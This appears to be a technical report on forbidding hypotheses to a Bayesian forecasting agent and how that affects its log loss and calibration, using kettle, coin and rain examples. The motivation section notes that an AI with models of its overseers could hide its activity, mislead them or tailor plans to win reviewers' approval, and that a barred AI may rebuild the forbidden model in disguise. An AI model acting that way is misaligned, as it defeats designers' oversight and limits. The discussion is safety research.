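# What forbidding certain hypotheses does to an agent's predictions and calibration

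## What it means to forbid a hypothesis, and why anyone would

An agent that learns from evidence starts with a set of hypotheses, weights each by how well it has predicted so far, and combines them to make forecasts. Designers usually make this set as rich as is practical, but they sometimes leave hypotheses out on purpose, including some they believe are true, because they fear what the agent could do with them or think it wrong for the agent to rely on them. The agent then has to predict a world containing something it is not allowed to represent.

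For example, a program might forecast a house's electricity use so that a battery can charge at the right hours. Its designers let it model the walls, the boiler, the fridge and the weather, but not the people who live there. One of those people is a nurse who works an early shift on half of all mornings, on days that can't be predicted from the calendar. She puts the kettle on before six on nine in ten early-shift mornings and one in ten other mornings. She turns the lights out by nine the night before an early shift, so anyone who shared the house would know which kind of morning was coming. The program can also detect the lights from the electricity meter, but the natural explanation of the pattern is that someone has to get up for work, and the program isn't allowed to model people.

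### Learning and keeping score

A hypothesis, in the sense that matters here, is a rule that gives a probability to every possible observation. "The kettle goes on before six with probability 0.7, every morning" is one. The prior is the weight that the agent gives each hypothesis before it has seen any data. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the program has only the 0.7 rule and a similar 0.2 rule, with a prior of one half each. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, and then rescales the weights so that they sum to one:

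P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence. After one morning with the kettle on, the weights move from one half each to 0.78 for the 0.7 rule and 0.22 for the 0.2 rule. The agent's predictive distribution is its probabilities for the next observation, averaged over its hypotheses by their current weights. The probability that the kettle is on the next morning is therefore 0.78 × 0.7 + 0.22 × 0.2, or about 0.59. Any such weighted average is called a mixture, wherever the weights come from.

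Log loss is a score for comparing forecasts. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in nats, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 that the kettle will go on scores 0.11 nats if it does and 2.30 if it does not. Clarke and Chanda (2025), in *Online Prediction for Streaming Observational Data*, describe log loss as what a forecaster loses in a game. The forecaster announces a probability q for each outcome, Nature produces an outcome by any means at all, and the forecaster loses ln(1/q) for that outcome. The logarithm makes the score "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by announcing the probabilities they really hold. Under mild conditions, log loss is also the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome, as Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) note in *Using stacking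 to average Bayesian predictive distributions*.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with one distribution when another is true. If p is the true distribution and q is the forecast, it equals the sum over outcomes y of p(y) × ln(p(y)/q(y)). A forecaster who knows the nurse's shifts has an average log loss of 0.33 nats a morning, because the nurse is not perfectly regular. A forecaster who gives the kettle a 50% chance every morning has a log loss of 0.69 nats. The divergence is the difference, about 0.37 nats a morning.

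Calibration, a separate property, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, 70% of them happen. The forecaster who gives the kettle 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated, because the kettle does go on early on half of all mornings. But that forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to tell apart cases with different true chances. Coverage is the matching idea for forecasts given as ranges. If the program gives a 90% range each day for the next day's electricity use, the true figure should fall inside the range on nine days out of ten.

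So barring the nurse can reduce accuracy without affecting calibration, but it can also ruin calibration, depending on what else is available. Calibration fails for the program that has only the 0.7 and 0.2 rules. According to Yao and colleagues, when the truth is missing from the list, Bayesian averaging eventually puts all its weight on the listed model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Here that is the 0.7 rule, which is 0.09 nats from the true rate of one half, compared with 0.22 for the 0.2 rule. The program will therefore settle on forecasting 70% every morning for something that happens half the time. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would have given exactly 50%, but Bayesian updating does not settle on them.

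### Epistemic exclusion

In *Epistemic exclusion*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) introduced the term "epistemic exclusion" for a limitation that would stop an AI from modeling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or would let it model that part only with a restricted class of models that rules out the best possible accuracy. Ideally the limitation would also be reflectively stable, meaning that an AI able to rewrite itself would not want to remove it. In this report, an exclusion is a set of hypotheses that designers deliberately bar an agent from using, and the permitted class is the set of hypotheses that remain. Every working model leaves something out, but an exclusion is an omission that designers chose and can often identify.

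Forbidding a hypothesis about one fact is hard because facts are connected. Yudkowsky asks how one would build an AI that was very good at predicting everything in the world except the contents of your basement. If the AI were simply barred from modeling the basement, it would probably build something that was not technically a model of the basement but played the same role, because doing so would improve its other predictions. The same problem arises in mathematics. A good mathematician who must never find out whether 333 is prime might also have to avoid adding up its digits, and working out 3 × (100 + 10 + 1) would reveal the answer.

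In the kettle example, if the designers strike out every hypothesis with a nurse in it, a flexible learner may still arrive at the rule "if the lights go out by nine, the kettle goes on before six with probability 0.9". That rule mentions no person and predicts just as well. It is harmless if the designers wanted to avoid simulating a mind, but it defeats the exclusion if they wanted to keep the program ignorant of when the nurse comes and goes.

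Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that nobody had investigated how to build a reflectively stable exclusion. He also thought that exclusions might not need to be perfect, since most would have a practical purpose that could be served without both zero knowledge of the forbidden subject and maximum accuracy about everything else.

### Why designers want one

One reason to forbid a hypothesis is to prevent manipulation. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) urges safety researchers to put more effort into AI designs that work without modelling people. It points out that a system with a good psychological model of its overseers could much more easily hide its activity or mislead them. Its argument about audits is perhaps better. Suppose a system designs a city's transit network and human reviewers like the plan. Their approval is decent evidence that the plan is good if the system has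 no model of what reviewers like, but weaker evidence if it does, because the system may have fitted the plan to their preferences.

Another reason to forbid a hypothesis is that the model itself might be mistreated. Many computations might produce beings that matter morally, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". A sufficiently detailed model of a person could share whatever makes a person matter, so a program that ran a thousand detailed copies of the nurse to guess when she would wake might have done something to a thousand beings that matter morally. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that modelling humans seems more likely to lead to mind crime than not modelling them. This worry motivates proposals such as the nonperson predicate (a test to certify that a computation is not a person) and the behaviorist genie (an AI limited to crude models of minds).

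A hypothesis may also be excluded for fairness, even when it is well supported and quite ordinary. According to FRA's *CJEU* (2011), a case summary from the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, an EU directive had allowed member states to permit different insurance premiums for men and women if accurate actuarial data showed sex to be a determining factor. After the Court of Justice ruled on that permission in March 2011, guidelines from the European Commission (2011) required insurers to apply a unisex rule when calculating individuals' premiums and benefits from 21 December 2012, although the data had not changed. Doctors have similarly argued over whether risk models should include a patient's race.

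The philosopher Tamar Gendler thought the conflict between rationality and fairness was general. In a passage quoted in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, she concludes that people whose society is organized around race apparently cannot be "both rational and equitable". The paper aims for a more hopeful conclusion, but her worry helps explain why excluding a hypothesis on grounds of fairness might make predictions less accurate, which could happen only if the hypothesis had some predictive value.

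### Four different prohibitions

Barring a hypothesis can mean several things, with different consequences. The most literal meaning is giving it a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies, so a weight that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. A very small prior works differently. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference by treating hypotheses as experts whom the agent trusts to varying degrees. An agent that learns by Bayes' rule can never fall behind an expert by more than ln(1/π) nats in total, where π is the expert's prior weight. At a prior of one in a million, the bound is 13.8 nats, however long the program runs. The nurse hypothesis gains about 0.37 nats a morning on the constant 50% forecast, so from that prior it would draw level in about 38 mornings. At a prior of zero, the bound is infinite and the agent never learns the hypothesis.

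A milder course is to allow only crude models of the forbidden subject, which is the second half of Yudkowsky's definition. The designers might let the household program represent an occupant as something that gives off heat and sleeps for about eight hours, with no plans or job. How much accuracy this recovers depends on how much of the occupant's behaviour such a model can predict. If it guessed the nurse's shift correctly on three mornings out of four, the program could forecast 70% or 30% depending on the guess, and its extra loss would fall from 0.37 nats to 0.29. The gain is small because log loss rewards confident forecasts only when they are right, and a model that is wrong on a quarter of mornings doesn't justify much confidence.

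Designers can instead withhold data, leaving every hypothesis in place but removing the observations that would favour the unwanted one. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest something like this when they say that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world seems much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. In the house, the designers could disconnect the evening meter readings. The program might then give some probability to a shift worker but still couldn't tell which sort of morning was coming, so it would forecast 50%, just as a program with a zero prior might. The two programs would differ once the evening readings were restored, because only the one that had merely lacked data could learn what they meant. Withheld information also tends to get back in through other data. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that even abstract puzzles carry information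 about the people who designed them, and a transit system is hard to specify without saying something about passengers.

Finally, designers can let an agent believe the hypothesis but forbid it to act on it. The unisex insurance rule comes close to this, since it governs how insurers set individual premiums, and an actuary can still know the mortality tables. The household program would correctly forecast the kettle at 90% or 10%, but the battery would charge as if the figure were 50%. The program's log loss and calibration would not suffer, but its decisions would. The designers could measure this directly by comparing the battery's schedule with one based on the full forecast.

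Philosophers writing about human prejudice have given reasons to prefer this last arrangement. *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue* rejects the idea of erasing our knowledge of stereotypes, because people without that knowledge could not recognize when someone suffers from being stereotyped. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* adds that people do not activate everything they have encoded, and can arrange their surroundings so that biasing information stays inactive. Both papers concern human minds, and although the general distinction also applies to software, it is unclear how far the point about activation does.

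The choice among these prohibitions should depend on the motive. Forbidding an agent to act on a hypothesis does nothing to prevent mind crime, because the agent has already built and run its model of the person. It gives some protection against manipulation, but if the prohibition fails, the agent still has the psychological knowledge to manipulate people. It may be all that anyone wants for fairness in pricing. Restricting the agent to crude models of people seems better suited to preventing mind crime, provided that someone can say how crude the models must be.

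### Where the truth sits

Much of learning theory assumes realizability, which means that the true hypothesis is in the agent's permitted class and has nonzero prior probability. Game theorists say that such a prior has a "grain of truth". When realizability fails, the model is misspecified. Giving the truth zero prior probability causes misspecification, and so does restricting the agent to crude models if the truth is not crude. Withholding data or forbidding action does not necessarily cause it.

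Without realizability, an agent still has bounded loss relative to every hypothesis it has, but Demski and Garrabrant list several things that can go wrong. Its weights may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be uncalibrated, its estimates of even a mean may be arbitrarily bad, and it may fail to identify causes. These failures aren't inevitable, since the forecaster who says 50% every morning misses the truth but remains calibrated. The prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that more data generally cannot cure a misspecified model. After ten years, the constant forecast still loses an extra 0.37 nats a day. Statisticians have responded with generalized Bayes, a family of updating rules that replace the likelihood (the probability a hypothesis gave to the data) or raise it to a power called the learning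 rate. A rate of 1 is ordinary Bayes, and a lower rate means slower learning.

The harm from misspecification depends partly on whether anyone could describe the true model. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three settings in their textbook *Bayesian Theory*, and Yao and colleagues restate them. In the M-closed setting, the true model is on the list, although nobody knows which one it is. In the M-complete setting, the true model exists but is off the list, and the analyst keeps to the listed models because they are easier to compute with or explain. The analyst can still judge each listed model by how well it would do if the true model held. In the M-open setting, the analyst knows that the true model is off the list but cannot write it down, for lack of time or expertise or because the problem is too hard.

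In *Model selection as point estimation*, Gutiérrez-Peña (2022) describes the same distinction in terms of belief. In the M-complete case, a person evaluates the listed models using a separate model that expresses their actual beliefs. In the M-open case, the person has no such model.

The boundary between M-complete and M-open is not sharp. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, read Bernardo and Smith as saying that a true model exists even in the M-open case. They prefer a stronger definition, under which no one can even conceive of a true model. Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013), in *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, give the works of Shakespeare, taken as a sequence of letters, as an M-open example because the sequence had a source but it makes no sense to model the mechanism. They also treat M-complete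 problems as a range, from almost M-closed to almost M-open. Clarke and Chanda concede that M-open has no precise definition and that two people may reasonably disagree about a given data set. The useful question for this report is whether the truth could be described, and by whom.

A deliberate exclusion usually belongs in the M-complete setting. Le and Clarke describe an M-complete truth as one that can be conceived but not written down, "or at least cannot be used directly". The last clause fits the household program almost exactly. Its designers could write out the nurse's shifts, and only a prohibition stops the program from using them, which is an unusual reason for a case to be M-complete.

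This puts the designers in a different position from an ordinary modeller. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe a "Bayesian principal-agent problem", after the economists' term for the difficulty of getting one party to act in another's interest. The Bayesian agent is certain that some hypothesis in its class is exactly true, but the scientist who built it is not. Normally the scientist only suspects that something is missing. Designers who exclude a hypothesis may know what is missing, and if so they can compute the divergence between what they believe and the best permitted hypothesis before the agent makes any forecasts. The figure of 0.37 nats was calculated this way.

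The extent of this advantage depends on what the designers have barred. An insurer can fit one pricing model with sex and another without it, then compare them on the same customers. Nobody can write down the true model of a human mind, so designers who bar such models can name what they have left out but can't specify it. Clarke and colleagues classify a consumer's purchases over time as M-open, and much of what happens in a real house is no more regular than that. When the reason for the ban is fear of mind crime, the lost accuracy is even harder to estimate. The direct way to learn what a forbidden model would have predicted is to run it, and if running it creates a person, the designers can't measure the loss without breaking their own prohibition. They would have to rely on cruder models or on similar cases where the forbidden thing is safe to compute.

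## Theorems on prediction when the truth is excluded

The forbidden hypothesis is safe to compute when it only describes a biased coin. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, with independent flips, and the designers permit the agent only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.5 or that it is 0.8. The agent assigns each a prior probability of one half. We know the true probability and the agent does not, so we can calculate exactly how much the exclusion worsens its predictions. Most of the reasoning carries over to far larger classes of hypotheses.

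### The mixture bound

The agent's first forecast for heads is 0.65, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8. If the coin lands heads, the weight on 0.8 rises to 0.615 and the second forecast is 0.685. The agent therefore assigned two heads in a row a probability of 0.65 × 0.685 = 0.445. Two heads have probability 0.64 under the 0.8 hypothesis and 0.25 under the 0.5 hypothesis, and averaging these with the prior weights gives 0.445 more directly.

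This works for any sequence y and any number of hypotheses. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the prior weights, the agent's successive forecasts multiply to

P(y) = w₁P₁(y) + w₂P₂(y) + …

No term on the right is negative, so P(y) is at least as large as any one of them. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, justify the same step by observing that "a sum is larger than each of its terms". Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the limit that Demski and Garrabrant state for falling behind an expert. For every hypothesis k,

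agent's total log loss ≤ total log loss of hypothesis k + ln(1/wₖ)

For the coin, ln(1/wₖ) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Even after a million flips, the agent's total loss is at most 0.69 nats above that of whichever permitted bias did better. The derivation doesn't assume that any permitted hypothesis is true, or even that the data are random, so the bound holds even when the true hypothesis is excluded or an adversary chooses every flip.

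### From a one-time cost to a cost per observation

If the designers had allowed 0.7 as a third hypothesis, with equal priors, the agent could never have fallen more than ln 3, or 1.10 nats, behind the truth. With 0.7 deleted, the bound still ties the agent to the 0.8 hypothesis, but that hypothesis now falls steadily behind the truth itself. Its KL divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.028 nats per flip

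and the figure for 0.5 is 0.082. The best permitted hypothesis is therefore 0.8. Over n flips, the agent's expected extra loss is at most 0.028 × n, plus the 0.69 nats it may spend on finding out that 0.8 beats 0.5.

*Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification* (Feder and Polyanskiy, 2021) divides the loss in the same way and calls the second part regret. For bell curves of fixed spread and unknown centre, it finds that the smallest regret a forecaster can guarantee is, in the long run, the same whether or not the truth is one of those curves. The usual Bayesian average does not quite achieve this minimum, because extreme observations can throw it off. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) similarly finds, for a wider range of learning problems, that the difficulty of learning depends mainly on the permitted class and much less on the range of possible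 truths outside it. Deleting the truth therefore increases the loss almost entirely through the first part, the distance, because it doesn't make the remaining hypotheses much harder to learn.

That conclusion assumes a good forecaster. Feder and Polyanskiy recount a result of Grünwald and de Rooij about forecasters that use the single best-fitting parameter value at each step instead of averaging. In some common one-parameter models, these forecasters' regret is multiplied by the ratio of the data's true variance to the variance under the best permitted hypothesis. If the true variance is four times the variance under that hypothesis, the regret is four times as large.

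The coin also shows how quickly the agent becomes confident. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.8 over 0.5 by 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4. After 100 flips with the expected 70 heads, the odds are about 224 to 1. The natural log of these odds, about 5.4, is 100 times the difference between the two hypotheses' divergences from the truth (0.082 and 0.028 nats). The agent now forecasts 79.9%, and with more data it settles at 80%. Its opening forecast of 65% was much better, with a divergence of 0.006 nats. As with the kettle, a mixture of the hypotheses would predict perfectly, but Bayes' rule does not settle on it.

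Individual runs vary a good deal. If 65 of the first 100 flips are heads, the odds favour 0.5 by about 4.6 to 1. The agent still prefers 0.5 in roughly one run in five after 100 flips, but in only about three runs in a thousand after 1,000 flips.

### Exclusion against a heavy penalty

If the designers keep 0.7 but give it a prior of one in a million, splitting the rest equally between 0.5 and 0.8, the agent's total extra loss never exceeds the 13.8 nats already given for such a prior. Excluding 0.7 entirely adds 0.028 nats of loss per flip. That loss passes 13.8 nats after about 490 flips, or slightly sooner if one counts the loss from choosing between 0.5 and 0.8, and reaches about 282 nats after 10,000 flips.

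For the first few hundred flips, though, both agents drift towards 80% and are almost impossible to tell apart. The 0.7 hypothesis gains 0.028 nats per flip on 0.8, so it takes about 466 flips to make up for its tiny prior. The penalized agent moves to 70% only after that, while the other keeps predicting 80%. The designers would learn very little from a trial of 200 flips about which agent they had built.

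A penalty acts as a temporary exclusion. It lasts for roughly ln(1/prior) divided by the distance to the best substitute, measured in observations. Making it last much longer takes extremely small priors. To keep the agent from adopting the 0.7 hypothesis for a million flips, the designers would need a prior of about 10 to the power −12,000. A penalty therefore seems an easy way to make the agent wait for strong evidence, but a poor way to ensure that it never adopts the hypothesis. A penalty also doesn't prevent mind crime, because the agent has to run the unwanted model to update its weight, however small that weight is.

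### Where the weights settle

The coin's slide towards 0.8 is an instance of a theorem in Berk (1966), *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Berk showed that, under certain conditions, the agent's weights end up confined to a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier. In current terms, these are the permitted hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. By the law of large numbers, each hypothesis's average log loss settles near its expected value over many observations. The gap in total loss between a nearer and a farther hypothesis therefore grows in proportion to the number of observations, and the odds in favour of the nearer one grow exponentially.

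With infinitely many hypotheses, the argument needs more care, because some hypothesis might always be having a lucky streak. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, extend Berk's result to agents who act, and they spell out a convenient set of conditions:

- The hypotheses have a finite number of parameters, which range over a closed and bounded set.
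- The probabilities vary continuously with the parameters.
- The prior gives some weight to every region of that set.
- A single bound, itself not too large on average, limits how far the log probabilities under the truth and under any permitted hypothesis can differ.

The last condition implies that every permitted hypothesis allows for everything that can really happen. A careless exclusion could violate the condition. If the designers permitted only "always heads", the first tail would have probability zero, so the log loss would be infinite and Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero.

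A finite version concerns noisy communication channels, where each input symbol has its own distribution over outputs. According to *Information, Estimation, and Prediction for Discrete Memoryless Channels via Poissonization* (2026), if the prior gives an input's true distribution zero weight, the predictions converge to the KL-nearest distribution with positive weight, provided that the nearest one is unique.

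When two hypotheses tie for nearest to the truth, the weights need not converge, as an example by Berk shows. *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025) illustrates the problem with a fair coin and two permitted biases equally far from it, say 0.45 and 0.55. As *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) describes it, the weight concentrates on one hypothesis, and each is equally likely to be the one. After 10,000 flips, a surplus of 100 heads over tails is ordinary and gives odds of about 500 million to one for 0.55, but a later run of tails can reverse them.

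Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the convergence result to classes that no finite list of parameters can describe, such as all smooth curves. Their consistency theorem needs the following, along with a technical limit on how far any permitted hypothesis can outdo the nearest one on average:

- The observations are independent draws from one distribution.
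- The nearest permitted hypothesis has a finite KL divergence from the truth.
- The prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of that hypothesis, with closeness measured in terms of log loss.
- The class is not too complex. Technically, a finite number of suitable sets must cover the hypotheses that lie farther away.

The weight on hypotheses beyond any fixed distance from the one nearest the truth then shrinks to zero. The condition on the prior is not enough by itself. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives counterexamples and a more accessible treatment of the theorem.

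Kleijn and van der Vaart also treat ties. In their example, the truth is a bell curve centred on 0, and the model allows only centres at or below −1 or at or above 1. The closest allowed centres, −1 and 1, tie at 0.5 nats from the truth. They call the situation "somewhat artificial", which is fair for ordinary modelling, but a deliberate exclusion might leave this kind of gap in the middle of a class. Ties or near-ties may therefore matter more here than in ordinary statistics.

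In another of their examples, the exclusion does little harm. An agent that estimates a curve while wrongly assuming bell-shaped errors can still converge to the right curve, because the nearest permitted hypothesis has the correct curve and differs from the truth only in its error distribution. The agent's uncertainty estimates are less reliable, and its intervals can lose their stated coverage.

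"Nearest" here means nearest in KL divergence, which can be an odd measure. Jewson points out that log loss goes to infinity as the probability forecast for the observed outcome goes to zero, so one outlier can greatly change which permitted hypothesis is nearest. If the forbidden hypothesis was the one that explained some rare event, the agent may settle on a substitute that accounts for that event but predicts ordinary events less well.

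### Missing even the best permitted hypothesis

Grünwald and Langford proved that a Bayesian agent's error rate can stay above that of the best permitted hypothesis, no matter how much data the agent sees.

The agent has to classify examples as 0 or 1. It has one good classifier, which is wrong on, say, 20% of examples, and an endless list of bad ones, each wrong on 35%. Every bad classifier is right on the easy examples, which make up 30% of the total. On the remaining hard examples, each bad classifier is wrong half the time, independently of the others. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent turns each classifier into a hypothesis by assuming that it errs at some constant rate. This assumption excludes the truth, since the real error rates depend on whether an example is hard.

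In a sample of 1,000 examples, about 700 are hard. The chance that a given bad classifier guesses all 700 correctly is one in 2^700. But the list of classifiers is endless, so one of roughly the first 2^700 probably labels every example correctly. Grünwald and Langford assume a prior that falls off slowly, at a rate close to 1/k for the kth classifier. That classifier's prior is therefore about 2^−700, and it gives the observed labels a probability close to one.

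The good classifier has a fairly high prior but makes about 200 mistakes in 1,000 examples. A hypothesis with a 20% error rate loses 0.72 bits per example, so it gives the labels a probability of about 2 to the power −722. Ignoring smaller terms, the lucky classifier's posterior probability is about four million times higher. More data will reveal the lucky classifier's errors, but by then another classifier, farther down the list, will have a perfect record on the larger sample.

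The argument works whenever twice the bad classifiers' error rate is less than H(μ), where μ is the good classifier's error rate and H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ). The largest gap it can produce between the agent's error rate and the good classifier's is about 0.16, when the good classifier errs 20% of the time and the agent about 36%. Putting a large prior probability on the good classifier does not help, as long as that probability is less than one.

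This is consistent with the mixture bound, which concerns log loss, while the failure here is in the number of mistakes. A broad mixture of bad classifiers can still achieve good log loss because the classifiers agree on easy examples and split on hard ones, so the mixture can be confident when confidence is justified and assign about 50% otherwise. Its log loss is about one bit per hard example and 0.70 bits per example overall, slightly better than the good classifier's 0.72.

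The mixture bound also limits the agent's error rate. Whenever the agent misclassifies an example, it gave the right answer a probability of at most one half and so lost at least one bit. Its total loss is at most about H(μ) bits per example, so its long-run error rate can't exceed H(μ). If the best classifier errs 5% of the time, the agent errs at most 29% of the time on average, and in the construction it errs about 14% of the time.

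This example does not contradict the convergence theorems, which assume a class that is either fairly simple or closed under mixing, because this class is neither. With a finite list of classifiers, the agent would find the good one. Steeper priors also shrink the gap, though they do not always remove it. Grünwald and Langford concede that Bayesians have seldom used this way of turning classifiers into probabilities when the classifiers output only 0 or 1. They also describe a simple rule that does reach the best permitted error rate, which is to choose the classifier with the lowest sum of its error rate on the data and a penalty for having a small prior. Still, Grünwald and van Ommen later found related problems in simulated regressions. Designers who exclude a hypothesis from a very rich class shouldn't assume that the agent will find the best remaining hypothesis.

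### Separating the two kinds of error

A more general bound comes from Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*. They compare an agent that has the wrong prior with an ideal forecaster that knows the truth, and average the KL divergence between their forecasts over the first T observations. To bound this average, they imagine a stand-in for the truth that takes only values the agent's prior allows. Then:

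average error ≤ misspecification error + statistical error

The misspecification error is the divergence between forecasts made with the truth and forecasts made with the stand-in, plus a fixed term, divided by T, for any mismatch between the agent's prior and the stand-in's distribution. The statistical error comes from having to learn the stand-in from data, and it vanishes as T grows. Any allowed stand-in gives a valid bound, and the one with the smallest total error gives the tightest.

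If the agent's prior has the wrong weights but rules out nothing that is really possible, the truth can be its own stand-in. The first part is then zero, and only the one-time term remains, which shrinks as 1/T. This is the case where a hypothesis is heavily penalized but not forbidden. If the prior rules out the truth, the first part usually stays above zero forever.

Jeon and Van Roy calculate the error from excluding the truth for an agent that predicts a number from d independent features, each with a random coefficient of variance 1/d, plus noise of variance σ². Barring the agent from using one feature leaves a permanent error of 1/(2dσ²) nats per observation. With ten features and a noise variance of 0.01, the error is 5 nats, which is very large. The missing feature moves the outcome much more than the agent expects noise to, so the agent keeps assigning very low probabilities to the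 outcomes that occur.

Designers can easily reduce, but not eliminate, the permanent error by adding the missing feature's variance to σ², so that the agent expects more noise. The error then falls to ½ ln(1 + 1/(dσ²)), or 1.2 nats in the same example. The agent has no more information about the barred feature than before, but its predictions are less confident. I expect this to be worth trying in most cases where designers remove a known influence, although the error falls only a little when the noise was already large.

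*Learning to Infer* (2026) gives another bound of this form, for an agent that combines several models. Its main terms are the divergence of a model's best member from the truth and a learning term of about d ln(n)/(2n), where d is the model's number of parameters and n the number of observations. Under an extra assumption, the remaining terms shrink faster, but the divergence is doubled. This makes the bound tighter when the divergence is close to zero, but looser in the long run when designers have excluded the truth, because the divergence does not shrink as n grows.

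### Distance and number

None of these permanent losses depends on how many hypotheses the designers bar. Suppose they permit every bias from 0 to 1 except those strictly between 0.69 and 0.71. This bars infinitely many hypotheses, including the true one, 0.7, but the agent can still use 0.69 and lose only 0.00024 nats per flip. It loses about 120 times as much per flip when 0.7 alone is deleted from a list of three hypotheses. At the lower rate, the total loss would take about 59,000 flips to exceed the one-in-a-million penalty.

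For small gaps, the excess loss grows with the square of the distance, so halving the width of the hole cuts the loss to about a quarter. If the designers exclude only the true bias, 0.7, there are still permitted biases arbitrarily close to it, and the long-run excess loss per flip is zero.

The same holds for barred features. Jeon and Van Roy's features are independent, so none can substitute for another. If a permitted feature had a correlation of 0.9 with the barred one, the same algebra would give a permanent error of 0.95 nats instead of 5. In the household example, the rule about the evening lights is a perfect substitute for the nurse hypothesis, so barring that hypothesis causes no permanent error unless the designers bar the rule too.

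## Theorems on calibration and stated uncertainty

Log loss combines every kind of error in one number, so it doesn't show whether an agent's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. As the kettle example showed, excluding a hypothesis can reduce resolution, calibration or both, and the two problems need different remedies.

### Reliable but uninformative forecasts

Suppose that half of all days have a 90% chance of rain and half have a 10% chance, in no predictable order. A falling barometer the evening before marks the wetter kind, but the designers bar every hypothesis that uses the barometer. The agent considers only hypotheses that give every day the same chance of rain, and it starts with all such chances equally likely. After n days, r of them rainy, Bayes' rule gives a forecast of (r + 1)/(n + 2), so the agent soon forecasts about 50% every day. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*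 (Dawid, 1982) uses this forecaster as an example. The forecaster ends up calibrated whenever the frequency of rain settles to a limit, even if the chance of rain varies from day to day.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower is better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A forecaster who uses the barometer scores 0.01 on nine days in ten and 0.81 on the tenth, which averages 0.09. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses the same numbers as an example of perfect calibration with a large loss of information. The two forecasters' average scores differ by 0.16, which is 0.4 squared, because 50% is 40 points too low on one kind of day and 40 points too high on the other.

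Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, separate the two ingredients of a forecast by sorting days into bins, one for each percentage the forecaster announces. One ingredient is how well the sorting puts similar days together, and the other is whether each bin carries the right label. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every strictly proper score (one that only the true probabilities minimize) splits accordingly:

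average score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is the score from always announcing the long-run average rate. Resolution measures how far the bins' actual frequencies lie from that average, and calibration error measures how far the labels lie from the bins' frequencies. For the Brier score, both are average squared distances. Here are four ways to forecast the same rain:

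| Forecast | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 10%, by barometer | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 75% or 25%, by barometer | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.0225 | 0.1125 |
| 50% every day | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% every day | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The timid forecaster in the second row is miscalibrated but still has less than half the loss of the calibrated forecaster who says 50% every day. With log loss, the same formula attributes all of the kettle program's 0.37 nats to lost resolution. Every flip of the coin from the previous section has the same chance of heads, so there is no resolution to lose, and the 0.028 nats per flip that the agent loses by settling on 80% is all calibration error.

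The rain agent could use the average rate over the two kinds of day, but the coin agent could not use any rate between 50% and 80%. Designers who bar a distinction can therefore usually preserve calibration by permitting the average across it, as long as that average doesn't change. If the wetter kind grows from half of all days to three quarters, the overall chance of rain rises to 70%. An agent with 1,000 days of experience at 50% would still predict about 52% after 100 days at the new rate. A forecaster with a barometer would stay calibrated without learning anything new.

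Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also distinguish information that a forecaster has but fails to use from information missing from the data. This matches the difference between barring a hypothesis and withholding observations. If the barometer readings were recorded, an auditor can fit a flexible reference model to them and estimate how much resolution the agent has lost. Without those readings, the auditor cannot tell the same loss from chance.

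Calibration is still worth having. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that a forecaster who is calibrated under the Brier score is also calibrated under every bounded proper score. This excludes log loss, which can be infinite. They also show that when someone acts on the forecasts, the calibration error, measured by the score that matches their decision problem, equals their regret. Regret here is how much lower their loss would have been if they had chosen the best fixed action for each announced percentage.

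No such rule covers resolution, whose value depends on the decision being made. Suppose carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting soaked is a loss of 4. Someone told every day that the chance of rain is 50% always carries the umbrella and loses 1 a day. With the barometer, that person would leave it at home on the drier days and lose 0.7 a day on average. If getting soaked is a loss of 20, carrying the umbrella every day is best even with the barometer, so the exclusion adds no loss.

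### Intervals that are too narrow

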